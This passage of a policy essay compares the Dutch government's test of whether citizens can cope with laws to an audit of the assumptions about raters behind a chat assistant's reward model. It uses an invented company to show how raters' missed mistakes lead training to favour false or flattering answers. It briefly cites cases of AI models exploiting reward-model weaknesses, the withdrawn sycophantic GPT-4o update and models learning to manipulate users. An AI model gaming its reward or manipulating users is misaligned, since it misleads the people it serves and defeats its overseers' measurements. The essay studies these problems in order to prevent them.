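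The government's 2028 review will examine how far ministries have carried out their strategies. This is easier to establish than whether laws have become easier to follow, which the review may not show. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't determine this for the period since 2018, partly because nobody had measured how doable policies were before the requirement. The next evaluators will face the same difficulty unless someone measures how people cope with particular laws.

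### Behavioural checks in impact assessment

Elsewhere, governments usually consider behaviour as part of regulatory impact assessment, in which officials define a problem, list possible responses (including doing nothing) and compare their likely effects. By 2021, every member country of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted some form of it.

In the European Union and the United States, official guidance has treated people's mistakes mainly as a possible reason to regulate. The European Commission's guidelines list behavioural biases alongside market failures as causes of policy problems. The US Office of Management and Budget gave behavioural biases their own heading when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, in November 2023. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003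 version. That version also acknowledges that people may process information badly, so American agencies can still cite people's mistakes as a reason to regulate, but they have less guidance on how to do so.

The Dutch test instead assesses whether people can cope with the new rule itself. A proposal can do well on one question and badly on the other. For example, subsidising pensions may make sense if people save too little because they put off decisions, but if they have to apply for the subsidy, the same people will probably put off applying.

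A more basic objection is that the people who carry out these checks have biases too. The OECD's *Behavioural insight and regulatory governance* examines how biases can affect oversight bodies and regulatory tools. An official who overestimates the government's control over events will underrate the option of doing nothing. One who knows which option the minister prefers may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Defenders of impact assessment reply that a fixed procedure makes officials think more carefully, but careful thought can also produce better arguments for a decision that someone has already made.

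More checks may make things worse if officials have no time for them. One Dutch official complained to Jacobs and colleagues that the government could invent new requirements faster than it could properly carry out the existing ones.

Governments still have reason to keep checks despite this objection, because officials who work without them have the same biases. But the objection is a reason to give little weight to an official's own prediction that people will cope. A trial with real citizens is better evidence because officials can't decide the result, although they can influence it by choosing who takes part.

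### Do the checks change the rules?

There is little evidence on whether any of this leads to different laws. The Dutch finance ministry has one of the most detailed records, because it rates the measures in its annual tax bill from 1 to 4. A measure rated 1 makes no relevant difference to what people have to do, while a 4 means that their capacity to act is a point of concern and the ministry carries out a fuller check. Parliament first asked for a test of the tax bill in December 2018, but the ministry gave the subject only one page in the bill for 2022. The following year it rated 29 measures and gave a 4 to one, on benefits for people in temporary shelter. It rated 28 measures in the bill for 2024 and gave none a 4.

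Officials may have given these ratings because they had already removed the worst problems from the measures, or because they judge their own proposals leniently. To find out which, someone would have to compare earlier drafts with the final versions or ask outsiders to rate the same measures.

The proposed exemption for gifts is a more encouraging case. The ministry of social affairs spent years preparing the bill and consulted many experts, as well as current and former benefit recipients. It discussed capacity to act at length in the explanatory memorandum. But the groceries case had also caused a public outcry, and the responsible minister had promised to do something about it. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the capacity-to-act requirement.

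Officials can carry out the test and still miss a serious problem, as happened with the reintroduction of student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, so they have to declare where they live. The education ministry considered this a proportionate burden because students had done the same under an earlier scheme. The agency that pays the grants planned 4,000 home visits a year to check the declarations. Its selection criteria made visits more likely for students with a migration background, students in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. When it found misuse, it routinely imposed the maximum fine of 50% of the amount wrongly received, although some students might have made an honest mistake. The minister apologised in March 2024.

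A thorough answer to the WRR's question about small errors and large consequences should have flagged the fines. At about the same time, the ministry was listing its own excessively harsh rules, and one of the seven it identified in student finance concerned this issue. The ministry therefore knew about the problem, but the official assessment of the new grant did not mention it. The biased selection of students is a different kind of failure, because it resulted from assumptions about which students were likely to cheat, and the test covers only what citizens can manage.

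## Auditing a reward function and its feedback protocol

An evaluator can reconstruct the assumptions behind a chat assistant's training much as Leeuw and Waltermann reconstruct those behind a law. The audit below uses an invented company and invented figures about its raters, but the studies it cites as evidence are real.

The company trains a chat assistant for the general public. It pays 400 contractors to compare pairs of answers, with one contractor judging each pair. They have 90 seconds per pair, can't search the web and can't declare a tie. The company instructs them to choose "the more helpful answer" and tells them that their votes will train the assistant. It fits a Bradley-Terry reward model with β = 1 to the votes. It also learns a second score from users' thumbs-up ratings, and this score makes up 20% of the total reward. It keeps the reward model fixed while the assistant trains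 on it.

The company has never written down its apparent assumption that contractors can spot a false statement within 90 seconds. An auditor would infer it from the time limit, then check the inference against the instructions, the training code and messages between the staff who set the limit. Those staff may have known that 90 seconds was too short and accepted it to save money. If so, they already know that contractors miss mistakes, and the audit would have to show them how the missed mistakes affect the assistant.

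| If-then claim and its "because" | Source in the protocol | Evidence | Test | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If raters compare two answers, the correct one will win, because raters can tell which answer is correct | 90 seconds per pair, no web search | None about these raters | Include pairs with a known mistake, and ask raters to name it after they vote | Allow more time and web searches, or send the topic to experts |
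| If a rater has to choose, her vote will show a preference, because she has one | No tie button | Mixed: people in PRISM often changed their scores for similar replies, but many of the replies had changed too | Repeat pairs a week later, some in the same order and some swapped | Add a tie button and randomise the order |
| If raters make mistakes, the mistakes will cancel out, because they are random | Bradley-Terry with one β | Against: raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views | Change only an answer's length, or only its agreement with the user, and compare the votes | Rewrite the instructions, or subtract a penalty for that feature |
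| If raters know that they are training the assistant, they will still vote for what they prefer, because they don't try to teach it | Introduction for new contractors | Against: people in experiments by Treiman and colleagues changed their behaviour when they thought they were training an AI system | Tell a random half of new raters and compare the votes | Ask which answer they prefer and which one the assistant should learn to give as separate questions |
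| If a user presses thumbs-up, the answer did her good, because she knows how it turned out | Button under each reply | Against: users in a trial liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew | Ask a random sample of users again a month later | Reduce the weight of the thumbs-up score or remove it |
| If some users rate answers, their ratings will represent everyone's, because they resemble the users who don't | Voluntary ratings | None about these users | Ask a random sample of all users for a rating | Use the random sample instead |
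| If the assistant's reward rises, raters will like its answers more, because the reward model can still predict their votes | Fixed reward model | Doubtful: Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons partly because policies exploit a reward model's weaknesses | Have raters compare answers from before and after training | Collect votes on the new answers and retrain the reward model |

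Before it sees any results, the company should agree on what to do if a test fails. Otherwise its staff may dismiss a failed test as flawed, especially if the release date is close.

Any such list will be incomplete. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would add the claim that a rater's vote doesn't depend on the material she judged earlier that day. Their audit framework sets thresholds for how large an effect must be to support their hypothesis, and they identify which of its predictions only a company with private data could test. They explain that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes the raters' identities, but usually don't record raters' workload, breaks or previous tasks. The invented company could easily record these. It would also need a test other than agreement between raters, because raters who share a bias agree with each other.

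### Can raters tell which answer is correct?

Suppose one answer in a pair contains a false statement that makes it more appealing. Raters who can check the statement choose the correct answer 90% of the time. The others choose it only 20% of the time, because they aren't guessing at random but voting for the answer that sounds better. If q is the share of raters who can check, then

share of votes for the correct answer = 0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7 × q

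The Bradley-Terry formula converts that share into a lead in reward:

| Raters who can check | Votes for the correct answer | Its lead in learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 42.9% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 |
| 10% | 27% | −0.99 |

The reward model learns to prefer the correct answer when q is above 0.3/0.7, or 42.9%, and the false one when q is below that. In the application letter example, 26.9% of raters chose the answer that caught the wrong company name. With these figures, only about 10% of raters would have been able to check the name.

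A small shortfall can have a large effect after training. When 40% of raters can check the answers, the correct one scores 0.08 lower than the incorrect one. If the assistant originally gave both answers equally often, training with a drift penalty of τ = 0.1 would reduce the correct answer's share from 50% to 31%.

The company could measure q by mixing pairs with known mistakes, chosen by experts, into the contractors' ordinary work. The contractors would vote under the usual conditions and then try to name the mistake. Given Wu's results on choice blindness, a general reason for a vote isn't enough. A specific reason, such as "It names the wrong company," is better evidence because the auditor can check it.

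The auditor would also have to measure the 90% and the 20%, since the threshold depends on them. In general it is

threshold = (0.5 − b) / (a − b)

where a is the share of checkers who choose the correct answer and b is the share of other raters who do. If b is 10% instead of 20%, the threshold rises to 50%. If b is 35%, it falls to 27%.

A simpler audit would count the votes for the correct answers without checking which raters noticed the mistakes. That would show whether the correct answers lead, but not what to do if they don't. If few raters notice the mistakes, they may need more time. If most notice the mistakes but vote for the warmer answer anyway, more time won't help, and the company should review its instructions.

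Suppose 200 contractors each judge a different pair and 100 of them name the mistake. The estimate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 57%, which just clears the threshold. If 50 of 100 contractors had named it, the interval would run from 40% to 60% and the result would be inconclusive.

The company would also need a separate result for each topic. If 80% of raters can check answers about spelling but only 20% can check answers about medicine, the average is 50%, which looks acceptable. But in medicine, the correct answer would get 34% of the votes, and its learned reward would be 0.66 lower than the incorrect answer's.

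Even a good result for the raters doesn't settle whether the assistant will learn to give correct answers, because users' ratings also count. Suppose the thumbs-up score puts the false answer 2 points ahead. With 50% of raters able to check, the correct answer leads by 0.20 in the raters' score, so its lead in the total reward is

0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.24

The raters pass their own test, but training still favours the false answer. The correct answer would need a lead of 0.5 among raters to outweigh the users' score, which requires about 60% of raters to be able to check it. An auditor who examined each claim separately would miss this problem.

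Experts can only plant mistakes they know about, so the test leaves out false statements that fool experts as well as contractors. The test also tends to be too easy if experts choose clear-cut mistakes to avoid arguments about the right answer. A good result is therefore better evidence that contractors catch ordinary factual slips than that they judge difficult questions well.

The usual measure of a reward model, how often it agrees with people's choices, would not reveal the problem. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models in the literature agree about 60 to 75% of the time. If only 10% of raters can check the answers, a reward model that always prefers the false answer agrees with 73% of the votes, so a developer who looked only at this figure would think the model was working well.

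### Questions for reward models and Reward Reports

In the same paper, Lambert and colleagues ask developers questions about their models, data and optimisation, many of which would be useful in this audit. They ask whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values, and whether hours of repetitive voting change what raters prefer. They also ask how many people are needed to represent a population, and whether a vote about healthcare should count the same as one about food.

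Some of their questions concern assumptions that the audit table leaves out. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may have biases that came from neither the raters nor the users. Developers who assume it learned everything from the votes would overlook these biases.

Lambert and colleagues also suggest testing the reward model itself. A tester can reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the score changes, compare the scores of harmful and neutral texts, or search for odd strings of text that score unexpectedly high. In the letter example, a tester could score answers A and B to see within seconds whether the reward model prefers the one that catches the wrong company name. This is much cheaper than hiring raters, but if the reward model prefers the other answer, the test wouldn't show why.

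The questions are most useful for deciding what to include in an audit. They have no pass marks, and answering them is optional.

Lambert and colleagues recommend Reward Reports, a type of documentation for reinforcement learning systems that Gilbert, Lambert, Zick and two others proposed in 2022. They see it as a way for developers to keep refining their training and deployment goals after a system is in use. This suits the invented company, whose thumbs-up score may change meaning as users get used to the assistant. If the company recorded each change to the score's weight and the reason for it, an auditor could check whether the assistant became more flattering afterwards. But a record of the company's intentions can't show how many contractors can find a mistake, so the company would still have to test this and add the result.

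### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document some of their assumptions. Under *Annex XI* (2024), they must describe their key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model "is designed to optimise for". They must also explain how they obtained and selected their data and, where applicable, how they checked it for bias. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, must also describe their evaluations in detail and, where applicable, their adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

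High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have their own list in the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*. Its wording on assumptions and optimisation is almost the same, but it specifically includes assumptions about the people the system is meant to be used on. It also covers labelling procedures where relevant.

Neither annex mentions assumptions about raters. A regulator could reasonably argue that "assumptions made" includes the assumption that contractors can spot a mistake in 90 seconds, but a developer could instead list assumptions about computing power or the languages its users speak. Annex IV's focus also differs slightly from the audit's, since the job applicants a system assesses are usually not the people who labelled its training data.

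The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), those for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The regulation left the wording of both annexes unchanged, but smaller companies will be able to provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

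For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* indicates how much detail regulators can expect. It recommends 400 words for the whole description of the training process, including its assumptions and what the model optimises for. It recommends another 200 words for explaining the main training choices, and 300 for explaining how the developer obtained and annotated the data.

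The form's sample description of training covers human feedback in one sentence: the developer trained the model on "a dataset of human preferences" in order "to align the model with human values". This assumes that the recorded preferences reflect people's values, which an audit would test. The invented company could truthfully say it trained its model on "a dataset of human preferences" whether 70% or 10% of its raters could find a mistake.

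The form is part of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories commit to documenting at least the information in the form, keeping it up to date and storing old versions for ten years after a model's release. An investigator could therefore see whether a company changed its description of its training after an incident. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency requirements.

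Signatories don't have to publish this documentation, though the code encourages them to consider publishing some or all of it. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models, can request the entries on training when it needs them for its work, and national authorities can obtain them through the AI Office. Those entries aren't intended for companies that build products on the model.

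The code also commits signatories to describe how a model is supposed to behave, including its principles and how it should prioritise conflicting instructions, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. An auditor could compare the votes with this description. If the description puts accuracy above warmth but the company's reward model scores warm answers with mistakes higher than accurate but less warm ones, either the description or the training has to change.

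| Instrument | What it could reveal about the invented assistant | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions of Lambert and colleagues | Who votes, whether they follow the instructions, and what the company does with disagreement | How good an answer has to be |
| Reward Reports | How the goals of training changed while people were using the assistant | How many raters can find a mistake, unless the company tests this |
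| Annex IV, if a high-risk system uses the assistant | Assumptions about the people the system assesses, and how people labelled the data | Assumptions about what raters notice |
| Annex XI and the form | The training method, its stated aim and how the company annotated its data | Evidence that the assumptions are true |

None of these instruments requires a company to state each behavioural assumption as a testable claim, or to say what it will do if the claim turns out to be false. A company could add these claims and planned responses to any of them.

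### Where the comparison with law breaks down

A law depends on predictions about how people will act. The Dutch gift rule, for example, works only if recipients recognise gifts and report them. A feedback protocol likewise depends on raters reading the answers and following the instructions, but it also uses their judgments as measurements. When a rater chooses answer B, the company treats her vote as a measure of how good B is.

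Training makes an assistant produce more of whatever its reward model overrates, so the reward model's errors are harder to correct for than a known, constant error in a measuring instrument. Suppose raters judge 99% of an assistant's possible answers fairly, but the other 1% contain an impressive false claim, and the reward model scores these above all the rest. An assistant that writes one answer will include such a claim 1% of the time. If it writes 64 answers and returns the one with the highest score, users will get a false claim 47% of the time.

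Laws also have loopholes, and tax advisers earn money by finding them. The difference is partly one of degree, since most benefit recipients aren't looking for weaknesses in the gift rule, whereas reinforcement learning favours any answer with a higher score, even when the score is high because a rater made a mistake.

An audit before training is not enough. Raters might find 70% of the mistakes in the original assistant's answers but a much smaller share in the trained assistant's, because training has favoured the mistakes they miss. The company therefore has to repeat the test on the trained assistant's answers.

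Another difference is who suffers when an assumption is false. Benefit recipients who can't keep records have to repay money themselves, but when a contractor misses the wrong company name in a job application, the applicant suffers and the contractor loses nothing. Raters therefore have less reason to complain about a bad protocol than citizens have to complain about a bad law, and users who might complain don't know how the company trained the assistant. Users do give thumbs-up ratings, but often before they know the consequences.

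In some respects, auditing AI is also easier than auditing a law. The company can randomly assign contractors to different instructions, compare thousands of votes within a week and train a small model on each set of votes. A ministry can seldom apply different laws to randomly chosen citizens, and it may take years to find out what went wrong. The Dutch ministries' poor record with the capacity-to-act test is therefore a warning about institutions, but not evidence that an assumption audit of a feedback protocol would be as hard.

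### Is it enough to test the assistant?

A developer could reply that if the assistant's answers are accurate and useful, it doesn't matter whether the assumptions about raters were true. Some evidence supports this view. KTO, for instance, can train good models even though it probably doesn't describe how raters think. Lambert and colleagues observe that developers already judge reward models by whether they are good for the final task.

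This argument is convincing when the outcome can be judged without relying on the same assumptions. For example, a program can check the assistant's answer to a mathematics problem, so auditing the raters would add little. But people usually have to judge whether advice about a letter is good. If the testers, like the raters, have 90 seconds and can't search the web, they will approve the same mistakes. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had this weakness.

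Outcome tests also come after training and don't identify the cause of a problem. If the trained assistant gives false medical advice, the company still has to find out whether the contractors missed the mistakes, the users rewarded them or the original language model already made them. A company may also use the same reward model to train its next assistant, as Lambert and colleagues point out, and so pass on an undiscovered fault.

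The audit can't replace outcome tests either. All seven claims in the table could be true and the assistant could still fail because of a programming error. If a company could afford only one kind of test, it should test what the assistant does, preferably with judges who have more time and information than its raters. The audit is most useful for choosing those judges and for finding the cause of a failure.

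### Paperwork, secrecy and pass marks

Another objection is that audits become paperwork. The Dutch experience makes this a serious worry, as does the Commission's form, which lets a developer describe its use of human preferences in one sentence. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 allows the AI Office to fine some operators for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but a description can be vague and still be true.

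An audit is harder to treat as a formality if it has to include a measurable claim, such as "at least 60% of raters can find the mistake in a medical answer." A test could disprove that claim, but not one as vague as "we train our raters carefully." The test isn't especially expensive. If 200 contractors each vote on 20 pairs of answers containing a planted mistake, at 90 seconds a pair, the voting takes 100 hours in total, although the experts' time would cost more. The company could also drop any claim whose failure wouldn't change its decisions. Its staff could still make the planted mistakes too easy to find, which is a reason to let someone outside the company choose them.

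Companies may also object that an audit would expose trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable, and the test itself requires some, because raters who knew which pairs contained planted mistakes would check those more carefully. But a company can publish that, for example, 50% of its raters found the mistakes, and how it measured this, without releasing the votes, the instructions or the reward model.

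Outsiders would still have to trust the figure. Lambert and colleagues note that independent researchers can test a closed chat model by talking to it, but have no such access to a private reward model. A company could let an auditor submit answers and see only their scores, which would be enough to check whether correct answers score higher. This would protect most secrets, though someone who could submit unlimited answers might use the scores to train a copy of the reward model.

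The objection that nobody has agreed how good is good enough is harder to answer. The 42.9% threshold is a minimum, at which neither answer has an advantage. Suppose the company wants the assistant to give the correct answer 95% of the time, starting from an even split and training with τ = 0.1. It then needs a lead of 0.29, so about 53% of raters must be able to check. For medical questions, the company might want 99% correct answers. It has to choose the target on other grounds, because the calculation only converts a target into a threshold.

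Many questions have no correct answer to plant as a test of raters. A pass mark for accuracy makes no sense if the company wants to know what a community finds offensive, or if raters have what Coyne calls authority to decide. If raters have that authority, the audit should instead examine whether the company chose them fairly and respected their decision.

The lack of a common standard is a reason not to give the whole protocol one grade. A company can still state what each group of raters is for, set a threshold for each claim and let others criticise it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework shows that researchers can propose thresholds before they have results, though others may not accept those thresholds.

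### Could the audit help someone manipulate people?

A company that learns which mistakes people miss could use this knowledge to deceive them. If the audit finds that users reward confident answers about medicine even when the answers are wrong, the company could correct the reward, or it could make the assistant sound more confident to get better ratings. Both uses rely on the same measurement, so no change to the audit table would remove the risk.

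Keeping companies ignorant of their raters' mistakes would not offer much protection, however. In simulations by Williams and Carroll, language models learned through training which users they could manipulate, without anyone describing those users' weaknesses to them. A company that doesn't measure its raters' mistakes may therefore end up with an assistant that exploits those mistakes without the company knowing.

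The risk depends on how detailed the results are. To check the claim about mistakes, the company needs only the share of raters who notice them in each topic. A file showing which individual users respond to flattery would be far more useful for manipulation, and the audit doesn't require one. The company could also delete the raters' identities once it has compared their repeated votes.

Checking whether a protocol disadvantages a particular group is harder, because the auditor may need sensitive information about raters, such as their religion or health. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 allows developers to use such data to detect and correct certain harmful biases, but only when strictly necessary and when other data wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Similar limits would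 make sense for records that show which people are easy to persuade, even where the law doesn't treat those records as sensitive.
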